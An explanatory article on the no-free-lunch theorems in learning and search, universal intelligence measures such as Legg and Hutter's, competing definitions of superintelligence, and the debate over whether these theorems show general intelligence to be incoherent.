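# No-free-lunch theorems, universal intelligence measures and superintelligence defined over real-world tasks

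## What do "general", "universal" and "super" mean when applied to intelligence?

General intelligence is competence over a broad range of tasks, or the ability to acquire it. Superintelligence is competence of that kind far above the human level. Both definitions depend on which tasks are included, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about that. Part of the disagreement concerns the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about learning and search. They show that all methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem, and some critics conclude that the idea of a generally superior intelligence is incoherent. Defenders of the idea usually reply that an intelligent system needs to do well only in the world that exists. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead proposed a formula that scores an agent over every environment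 a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition and the argument Good built on it appear in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument only requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, not at all intellectual activities.

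The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more guarded definition in his 2014 book on the subject. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat this tentative definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, while "of interest" excludes an unknown number of domains, and the definition does not specify whose interest counts. Bostrom's earlier short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), has the same gap because it requires superiority over the best human brains in every "significant" cognitive domain. He also had a separate category for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which, as *AI as IA* (2025) explains, vastly surpasses people in one field and is of no use outside it.

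Definitions also differ in which humans a superintelligence must outperform. Good's standard is the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, sets a much higher standard. Under its definition, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date is needed because people could otherwise match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

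A usable definition therefore has to state the range of tasks it covers and the standard of performance it requires. From here on, "superintelligence" means a system that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks in a stated range.

### Tasks, environments and policies

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats every test of intelligence as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts on the environment, which returns observations and numerical rewards that indicate how well the agent is doing. The paper's example is a game played with two 50-cent coins. In each round, the player guesses how many coins will land heads and keeps both if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar won or missed is the reward.

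A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history of play. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one, because one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess one" wins 18% of the rounds and "always guess two" wins 81%.

A task is an environment together with a standard of success. In *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a coherent definition, Majumdar (2026) represents a task as an environment paired with a function that scores the full history of an episode. In the coin game, the rewards already provide the standard of success.

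Even on a single task, scoring agents requires choosing how much late rewards count relative to early ones, and that choice can determine which agent is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Definitions of AGI divide in a similar way. Some concern what a system can do straight away and others what it can learn to do, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

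### Inductive bias and simplicity

A player who suspects the coins are unfair can keep count and change the guess if heads come up too often. The player is then assuming that the coins will keep behaving as they have so far, which past throws cannot prove. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions like this one that lead it to expect some patterns over others, and every learner that goes beyond its data needs one.

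Legg and Hutter illustrate the point with a standard question from intelligence tests: continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, and they get credit for doing so.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string of ones and zeros usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix a universal Turing machine as the reference machine, whose language sets the lengths. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer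 that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for any reasonable machine.

### Better at what?

"Better than humans at everything" can now mean three quite different things.

Calling an intelligence "general", "universal" or "super" can mean that it does better than others on every possible problem. This covers every rule by which an environment could respond to an agent, including rules without any pattern. Most of these environments have no finite description and little structure for an agent to learn from. The no-free-lunch theorems are about averages that give equal weight to every environment in collections of this sort.

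It can mean better in every computable environment, that is, every environment whose behaviour a program could simulate. Universal intelligence is competence across this range. The range is still infinite and has no upper limit on complexity. It includes games of chance, because a program can compute the probabilities of a coin toss without being able to predict the result. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, as most researchers assume, the range also includes everything that could happen in the actual world, as well as many things that never will.

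Or it can mean better on nearly all the tasks people care about, which is Bostrom's claim. Genewein and colleagues call this "artificial superintelligence". They use "universal AI" for a theoretical limit, defined over all computable tasks, that no computer can reach.

Public arguments often shift from one range to another. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper on specialization, was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's actual time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first assumes ideal resources and the second actual ones. Neither contradicts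 the modest claim that people can learn a broad range of useful things, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept.

No agent can literally be superior on every problem in the two wider ranges, and showing this doesn't require a theorem. Some environments give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so no agent can do better than another. In others, a more intelligent agent can do worse. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so an alert player soon says "Yes" every time. In the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes", so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "No" and survive.

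A sensible claim about a very wide range therefore has to be about an average. This holds even for AIXI, the ideal, uncomputable agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI earns the highest average reward under a particular weighting of environments, but not the highest reward in every environment.

### The overall score as a weighted sum

When some tasks count for more than others, the average is a weighted sum. For a system A and a list of n tasks,

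S(A) = w₁p₁(A) + w₂p₂(A) + … + wₙpₙ(A)

Here p₁(A) is A's performance on task 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight of that task. The weights add up to 1. A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight on each. Majumdar defines overall competence this way, as the expected performance on a task drawn at random from the distribution, with fixed limits on computing power, memory and time. He concludes that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

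A small invented example shows how much can depend on it. Systems A and B face three tasks: translation, accounting and driving.

| | Translation | Accounting | Driving | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, B leads. Suppose instead that driving has weight w and that translation and accounting share the rest equally. A then scores 0.85(1 − w) + 0.1w, or 0.85 − 0.75w, and B scores 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.6 + 0.3w. A leads when 1.05w < 0.25, that is, when w is below about 0.24. An accountancy firm with international clients would choose A and a courier company would choose B, although both are comparing the same two systems.

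The ranking can change with the weights only because each system beats the other on at least one task. If A had matched or beaten B on all three tasks, no choice of weights could have ranked B higher. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense matches or beats humans on nearly every task, so only a heavy weight on the few exceptions could rank humans higher.

Adding up weighted scores is itself disputed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities hide weak ones, and proposes a family of averages, such as the geometric mean, that penalise imbalance to different degrees. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives A about 0.42 and B about 0.69, because A's bad driving lowers its score sharply. A regains the lead if the weight on driving drops below about 0.14. Majumdar proposes another measure, the score that a system reaches on all but a permitted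 fraction of tasks. A wins by 0.8 to 0.6 if that fraction is 40%, but loses by 0.1 to 0.6 if it is 10%.

Designers of human intelligence tests have long had to decide which problems to include and how much each one counts, and Legg and Hutter note that culture, values and theoretical outlook all influence these choices. Müller and Bostrom faced the same problem of weighting when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines able to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. They later thought it might have been better to specify whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. An astronomer's work counts as much as a shop assistant's on the first reading, but hardly at all on the second. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to adapt quickly to tasks that have "utility", but they leave utility undefined, mentioning economic value and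 societal agreement as candidates.

Computable environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which makes the weights depend on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues mention two ways to favour tasks of "current and future human interest". One is to exclude all other tasks, which would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees for universal AI. The other is to give the favoured tasks a higher probability. Someone would still have to decide which tasks those are and how much each counts.

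## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The simplest weighting gives every possible task the same weight. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute showed that every method then gets the same average score, including methods nobody would choose. He proved this first for programs that learn from examples and then, with William Macready, for programs that search for good solutions. The reasoning relies on counting, and an example with three boxes is enough to show it.

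### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a program sees some inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of other inputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their "off-training-set" error, which counts only mistakes on inputs absent from the training data. He scored each prediction as right or wrong, a rule called zero-one loss, and proved that any two algorithms have the same expected error when it is averaged evenly over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

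Suppose there are three boxes, each of which is either empty (label 0) or holds a prize (label 1). The boxes are the inputs, and a function assigns a label to each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, where the digits give the labels of boxes 1, 2 and 3 in order. If a learner opens boxes 1 and 2 and finds a prize in each, only 110 and 111 fit that result. These differ on box 3, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue is right for one function and wrong for the other, as is a learner that expects it to break. Each of the other possible findings in boxes 1 and 2 also leaves two functions that differ on box 3, so every rule for predicting the third box from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

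Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit a set of observations. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input, so every prediction is right for one fitting function in k. Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18, and the learner knows that inputs 4, 8 and 11 have labels 4, 8 and 11 respectively. Most people would guess label 0 for input 0 because of their inductive bias. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and each of the 19 labels is the right answer for exactly 19¹⁵ of them.

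The theorem holds only if the score leaves out inputs the learner has already seen. If the two opened boxes also counted, a learner that repeated what it found in them would average 2.5 right answers out of 3, and one that contradicted it would average 0.5. That difference would come from memory, and Wolpert wanted to measure generalisation.

The scoring rule also matters, because some rules favor guesses near the middle of the range. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2 and the penalty is the square of the error. Always guessing 1 then gives an average penalty of 2/3, and always guessing 0 gives 5/3. Wolpert acknowledged that algorithms can differ in this way under quadratic loss. He added that even then any algorithm is equivalent on average to a "randomized" version of itself, so the advantage doesn't come from learning.

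The theorem also applies to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A scientist sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the held-out part. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a colleague who has the same candidates but always picks the one that predicts worst. Both procedures are rules for getting from data to predictions, so by the theorem they perform equally well on average. Wolpert grants that it is difficult to produce functions on which the colleague does better, and hard to imagine a scientist who would work that way. He concludes that the general trust in cross-validation rests on an assumption, not yet formalised, about which functions are likely.

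A learner with no bias at all cannot get the missing assumption from past success. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each complete past problem as a single data point in a larger learning problem. The input is the problem's place in the sequence, and the label is the whole function. By the same count as before, if every sequence of problems has equal weight, the problems solved so far leave every possible next function equally likely.

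Many proofs nevertheless show that learning works, and they are compatible with Wolpert's. Typically, they guarantee that a learner choosing from a small class of functions will probably have about the same error rate on fresh data as on its training data, though both rates may be high. In the example with 19 labels, the straight-line functions form a class of 361. Ebtekar and colleagues construct an equally small class of cubic functions, one of which fits the same three observations and gives input 0 the label 9. The guarantee holds for both classes, so it doesn't help choose between them. Wolpert also objects that these results usually hold the true function fixed and average over possible data sets, whereas an actual learner has one data set and doesn't know the true function.

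### Searching for a solution

In a search problem nobody hands the program any examples. It queries points one at a time, finds out the value of each, and tries to reach a good one quickly. A search algorithm is thus a policy for choosing queries. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂

Σ_f P(dₘʸ | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(dₘʸ | f, m, a₂)

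Here f is a function that assigns a value to every point, and Σ_f sums over all such functions. m is the number of different points queried so far, and dₘʸ is one particular sequence of m values, in the order the algorithm found them. P is the probability that the algorithm gets exactly that sequence when it runs on f. For a deterministic algorithm, P is always 1 or 0, so each side of the equation is the number of functions that produce the sequence.

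The equation can be checked with the boxes. The first box an algorithm opens is empty under four of the eight functions and full under the other four, whichever box it is. The second box splits each group of four into two and two, even if the algorithm chose it based on the first result, and the last box splits each pair. So for every algorithm, each of the eight possible sequences of results comes from exactly one function. Wolpert and Macready's general proof repeats this step by induction. Because the functions include every combination of values, the values already found carry no information about the value at a new point.

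Suppose the aim is to find a prize by opening as few boxes as possible. For each function, the table shows how many boxes you have to open with each of two opening orders.

| Function | Order 1-2-3 | Order 2-3-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | no prize | no prize |
| 001 | 3 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders need an average of 11/7 queries (about 1.57) over the seven functions that contain a prize, as do the other four orders. A rule that uses earlier results to choose the next box can't improve on this, because every result before the first prize is an empty box, so the rule opens boxes in a fixed order until then.

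The same holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the sequence of values found. Wolpert and Macready apply this to hill climbing, a popular method that moves step by step to better neighbouring points. Averaged over all functions, it finds high points no faster than hill descending, which moves to worse ones, and neither is faster than picking points at random. An algorithm that does better than random search on some functions must do worse, on average, on the rest. Wolpert and Macready also proved a similar theorem for functions that change during the search, averaging over all the ways they might change.

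### What the proofs assume

The theorems require both the set of points and the set of values to be finite. Wolpert and Macready note that any search on a digital computer meets this condition. Functions on the real numbers do not, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) proves that equality holds for them only in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert and Macready count only queries to distinct points. This is a real restriction, because many practical algorithms keep no record of the points they have queried and return to the same ones. A searcher that opens three different boxes finds a prize under seven of the eight functions, whereas one that opens box 1 three times finds a prize under only four. Wolpert and Macready avoid this difference because they count the second searcher's three queries as one. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), the theorem fails once algorithms may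 revisit points and the revisits count.

Computing time doesn't count either, so an algorithm that takes a second to choose its next query ties with one that takes a year if they find the same values. The theorems apply only to algorithms that treat the function as a black box, which returns a value for each query and nothing else. That excludes branch and bound, which uses the known values of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates.

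Finally, every function has the same weight. The search result does not require equal weights. Wolpert and Macready point out that all search algorithms also perform equally well on average when the values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever it is. Suppose each box independently has a 90% chance of holding a prize. The function 111 then has a weight of 0.729 and 000 a weight of 0.001, yet no order of opening the boxes is better than another. Learners, however, do not all perform equally with these weights. One that always predicts a prize is right 90% of the time and one that always predicts an empty box is right 10% of the time, although neither has used any data.

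### Closure under permutation

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition under which a no-free-lunch result holds for search. Igel and Toussaint (2003) restate this "sharpened" theorem in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*. When the functions in a set are weighted equally, all search algorithms perform equally on that set, by every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

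A permutation rearranges the inputs. It moves the contents of the boxes around without adding or removing a prize, so it can turn 100 into 010 or 001 but never into 110. A set is closed under permutation if it contains every rearrangement of each of its members, as {100, 010, 001} does. A searcher who knows that the function comes from this set knows that there is exactly one prize, but this doesn't help to find it, because every position remains equally likely. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains the theorem in the same way: even a searcher who knows how many of the untested points have each value has no reason to prefer one of those points.

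The set {100, 110, 111} is not closed, because 010, 001 and others are missing. The prizes always fill the boxes from the left, so order 1-2-3 always finds one on the first query, while order 2-3-1 needs an average of 5/3 queries.

For closed sets, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* reports that if a search space has N points and n of them are satisfactory, the expected number of queries until the first satisfactory one is (N + 1)/(n + 1). With three boxes and one prize, the expected number is 2. With a million points and one solution, it is about half a million, and no algorithm can do better on average.

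Igel and Toussaint also counted the closed sets. The eight functions fall into four groups by number of prizes: one function has none, three have one, three have two and one has three. A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed, or about 6%. The share falls extremely fast as problems grow. With eight boxes there are 256 functions in nine groups, so 511 of more than 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets are closed, a fraction Igel and Toussaint put at about 10⁻⁷⁴.

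This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives every set of functions the same chance, and people don't choose problems at random. The number of closed sets also rises, from 15 to 511, even as their share collapses, so the sets that matter in practice could in principle be among them. Igel and Toussaint therefore looked for conditions that rule out closure. One is a limit on steepness. Suppose some points are neighbours, and the values of neighbours always differ by less than the widest range that any function in the set covers. If the inputs of a function with that widest range are rearranged so that its highest and lowest values become neighbours, the rearranged function breaks the limit. It is therefore not in the set, so the set is not closed. A cap on the number of local minima, points with lower values than all their neighbours, also rules out closure if it is below the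 maximum that rearrangement could produce.

Streeter (2003) showed that algorithms' average performance can also differ over sets of functions with sufficiently short descriptions, or when functions are weighted by description length. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on restricted classes of functions and presents them as a challenge to the theorem's universality. Under the sharpened theorem, such differences are expected for classes that aren't closed under permutation.

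Igel and Toussaint then extended the condition to unequal weights. All algorithms tie, by every measure, if and only if functions that are rearrangements of one another have equal weight. For example, 100, 010 and 001 must have the same weight, and so must 110, 101 and 011, but the two groups may have different weights. That is why no order had an advantage when each box had a 90% chance of a prize. Weights picked at random from a continuous range would meet the condition with probability zero, because it requires some of them to be exactly equal.

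If a set fails the condition, that guarantees only that some pair of algorithms will differ by some measure of performance. It doesn't establish which pair, which measure or how large the difference is, so the benefit may be very small. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

### Equal averages and unequal margins

Two algorithms with the same average can still differ in how often each is faster than the other, and by how much. In the table above, order 2-3-1 is faster under three functions (001, 010 and 011), by one query each time. Order 1-2-3 is faster under only two, by one query under 101 and by two under 100. Each order gains three queries in total, as the theorem requires.

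Wolpert and Macready call such asymmetries "head-to-head minimax distinctions" and prove that they exist with an example of three points and three values. The asymmetry gives a reason to prefer one algorithm to another without knowing anything about the function, at least for someone who mainly wants to avoid doing much worse than that particular alternative. It doesn't necessarily identify a best algorithm, because the preferences can form a cycle. Order 1-2-3 has an edge over 2-3-1, which has the same edge over 3-1-2, which has the same edge over 1-2-3.

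Wolpert says informally that each of two algorithms beats the other on "as many" functions. He means a count that weights each win by its size. By an ordinary count, one algorithm in the example wins on three functions and the other on two.

In 1997 Wolpert and Macready did not know how common or how large these asymmetries are. They proved that none can arise when two algorithms have sampled no points in common, as might happen with two hill climbers that start far apart. Wolpert later speculated, without proof, that head-to-head differences might justify cross-validation over its opposite, which is to choose the candidate with the worst cross-validation score.

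### Free lunches in self-play

A program that learns a game by self-play uses training games to choose a champion, which then plays an opponent the program does not control. Wolpert and Macready showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that some training methods are better than others for this task, even when their results are averaged equally over every possible payoff function.

Their smallest example has two strategies for the champion, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of ½ or 1. That makes four payoffs and 2⁴ = 16 possible payoff functions. The champion's score is the payoff it gets against the most damaging reply. Without training, each strategy guarantees a payoff of 1 under only four of the sixteen functions, so its average score is 0.625.

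With two training games, one method is to play strategy 1 against both replies. It then chooses strategy 1 if both games give a payoff of 1, and strategy 2 otherwise. This method secures a payoff of 1 under seven of the sixteen functions and averages about 0.72 across all sixteen. Another method plays each strategy once and chooses the one with the higher payoff. It secures a payoff of 1 under six functions and averages about 0.69.

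The 1997 theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only scores that depend on the values an algorithm has found. A champion's score also depends on replies that it may never have met in training. Testing every reply to one strategy shows what that strategy guarantees, whereas playing a single game against each strategy shows this only when the result is the worst possible. The average still weights all payoff functions equally, but the resulting guarantees are not evenly distributed. Under nine of the sixteen functions, neither strategy guarantees more than ½.

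The advantage persists in larger games. With ten strategies, ten replies to each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an average guarantee of 0.091 without training, 0.100 for the method that tries each strategy once, and 0.123 for the method that exhausts the replies to one strategy. They describe the best method as superior on all problems, but in their simulations it was better only on average. With continuous payoffs, it did at least as well as the other method on 62% to 74% of the payoff functions, depending on the size of the game.

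Self-play is therefore an exception for one kind of score, and competition between agents isn't enough to create that exception. Wolpert and Macready found that equality still holds in standard models of biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a later contest.

### Particular sets of tasks

An algorithm's expected performance under any task distribution is a weighted sum, like the overall scores of systems A and B. Wolpert and Macready write the weights as P(f), the probability of encountering the function f, and describe the sum geometrically as a measure of how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the distribution. An algorithm scores highly if it does well on the functions that have most of the weight.

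The theorems don't determine which algorithm is best for a particular uneven distribution, or by how much. Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, because the algorithm has to fit the particular structure. For example, if the prizes fill the boxes from the left, order 1-2-3 needs one query and order 2-3-1 needs 5/3 on average. If they fill the boxes from the right, so that the possible functions are 001, 011 and 111, order 1-2-3 needs two queries on average and order 2-3-1 needs 4/3.

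A searcher might know that the prizes start at one end without knowing which end. The five functions that fit are 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001. If they are equally likely, orders 1-2-3 and 2-3-1 both average 1.6 queries. Order 1-3-2, which tries both ends first, averages 1.4, so even this vaguer knowledge helps, but only if the algorithm uses it.

Wolpert later proved that all algorithms also perform equally well when the average runs over all possible task distributions instead of all functions. Knowing that a distribution weights functions unevenly, but not how, therefore gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another. Once the weights are specified, algorithms can differ enormously. If all the weight falls on functions whose only solution is the first of a million points, an algorithm that checks that point first needs one query, and one that checks it last needs a million. The faster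 algorithm does worse on other functions, which offsets its advantage in the overall average, but those functions have no weight in this distribution and so don't affect its score.

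## How do critics get from these theorems to the claim that general superintelligence makes no sense?

The no-free-lunch theorems are about methods of learning and search, and their proofs don't involve intelligence. To use them against general superintelligence, critics have to add a premise about what "general" means. They have done so in several ways since 2017 and reached different conclusions. Some think superintelligence is impossible, while others expect machines to match or overtake people at everything and object only to the word "general".

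### From Chollet to LeCun

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, argued against Good's idea that machines would design ever better machines in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the central passages in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing" as general intelligence, and that we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. He said that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a person's in being human. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, he wrote, might never learn to use its eight limbs and might not survive more than a few days.

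The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further the same year, in an essay he later updated on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that superintelligence can be defined but cannot exist. He based this on a looser "No Free Lunch principle": adapting a brain, a network or an organism to do one thing handicaps it at something else. He did not rely on the theorems themselves, because they cover every possibility regardless of how likely it is.

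Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, was more careful in a 2022 podcast interview quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards said that the mathematics rules out artificial general intelligence only if the term means "literally good at anything". The set of all possible tasks includes bizarre ones that nobody needs, and for the tasks people want done, he said, "we don't have a mathematical proof". He accepted that a machine could be as general as a person, and perhaps more so, but he doubted that any single system would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

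Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on a December 2025 podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialised (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). The episode's description quotes him using nearly the same words about the plan to reach superintelligence by giving language models more and more training, which is a different target (The Information Bottleneck, *EP20*, 2025).

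LeCun is much more open to the idea of superintelligence than to that of general intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he cites the theorems against any "completely general intelligence", but says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it implies nothing about whether human intelligence is general.

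### "No method wins on every problem"

The argument that leans most directly on the theorems runs like this:

1. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, every method performs equally well.
2. So no method outperforms the others on all possible problems.
3. A general intelligence would have to outperform the others on all possible problems.
4. So there can be no general intelligence.

Wolpert and Macready proved line 1 under the conditions described earlier. Line 2 follows because a method that did better on every problem would also have a better average. Line 3 is a definition that hardly anyone who uses the term accepts. Hassabis, for example, uses it to mean a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. If his definition replaces line 3, the conclusion no longer follows.

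The theorem shows only that no method does better on average than guessing when every possible problem counts equally, however intelligent the system that uses it. Chollet's paraphrase of the theorem is accurate if "across all possible problems" means averaged over all of them with equal weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI also quotes, called this result trivial and thought citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

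LeCun told Manyika that, according to the theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. But the theorems compare one method with another and do not count learnable tasks. The count comes from a separate argument, which LeCun alludes to when he says that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs. Most conceivable tasks therefore have no pattern that would let a learner succeed with less than a full table of answers.

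That is true, but it doesn't show how often anyone meets such a task. *counting arguments and ai* mocks a similar argument, that no machine could hold a conversation because fifteen minutes of talk has about 10²⁷⁰ possible "situations". Almost all of them are nonsense that no speaker would produce, and the rest resemble one another, so a learner does not have to handle each one separately.

Line 3 equivocates on the word "general", which means "over all possible problems" in the theorem but "over the things people can do or need" in most discussions of AI. Byrnes illustrates the two senses with ordinary English. A general proof of a theorem covers every case, whereas someone who says that in general Boston has nice weather doesn't mean that it always does. He uses the term "artificial general intelligence" in the second sense.

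*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) makes a similar point about physical fitness. The basketball player LeBron James would probably learn to juggle faster than most of us, and nobody finds it odd to say he is fitter. But if fitness meant average performance across random positions in the solar system, every human would score zero. That average would be useless for comparing athletes, even though the arithmetic would be correct.

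The same shift of meaning does much of the work in the paper that LeCun wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and their table of seven entries finds each one wanting:

| AGI as | Fault |
|---|---|
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent |
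| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent |
| Doing nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Not consistent |
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Not consistent |
| A wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

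The paper gives one definition twice, with a different fault each time, and notes that some definitions fail for more than one reason. It credits the definition once to OpenAI and once to researchers who had discussed it.

Critics combine the charges of inconsistency and infeasibility to rule out every definition of general intelligence. They argue that no finite system can meet a definition that covers every task, and that a definition that covers fewer tasks isn't general. But the charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" has to mean "universal", which is what the critics set out to show. The word is also used more narrowly, as in "general practitioner", which describes a doctor who doesn't perform heart surgery.

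Goldfeder and colleagues object to the sixth entry, Legg and Hutter's, because a finite system cannot achieve strong ability over all computable environments. A further problem with this verdict is that Legg and Hutter's formula sets no minimum score. It gives a weak agent a low score and a better agent a higher one. It also gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem about even averages does not apply to it.

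The paper proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The paper measures such a system by how quickly it learns new skills. The system need not master every human task at once, and it may consist of several specialised modules. This is close to Bostrom's superintelligence with time allowed for learning, and it is more demanding than some of the definitions in the table, which a machine could meet by matching an educated adult. If the theorems ruled out superhuman performance over a broad range of tasks, they would rule out this proposal too.

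### Are people general?

The proofs apply equally to brains and computers. If they showed that general intelligence is impossible, they would rule it out for people too, yet people have learned surgery, accountancy and the piano. Opponents take this as a sign that the argument is flawed.

The critics accept that human intelligence is not general either. LeCun calls it "very specialized", a set of abilities that evolved because they were useful for survival, and argues that if it were not, a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They add that humans cannot navigate by echo as well as echolocating animals do.

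This answer is consistent, but it makes the argument much less interesting, because "specialised" now describes any range of abilities short of all possible problems. People with specialised intelligence built aircraft and worked out the structure of DNA, so a machine could do the same, and more, while remaining specialised. It could also replace an accountant despite performing very badly on most conceivable functions. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves insist that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.

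The chess example is also evidence of how well humans play one game, whereas generality concerns how many different things a person can do or learn. Hassabis replied along these lines on X. According to The Decoder, he conceded that Carlsen's play may not be strictly optimal, since Carlsen has limited memory and time for each move. He found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

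Hassabis also conceded part of the theoretical case, writing that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. His claim that brains are general concerns what they could learn in principle. He extended it to the large AI models now in use, arguing that both brains and these models are approximate Turing machines.

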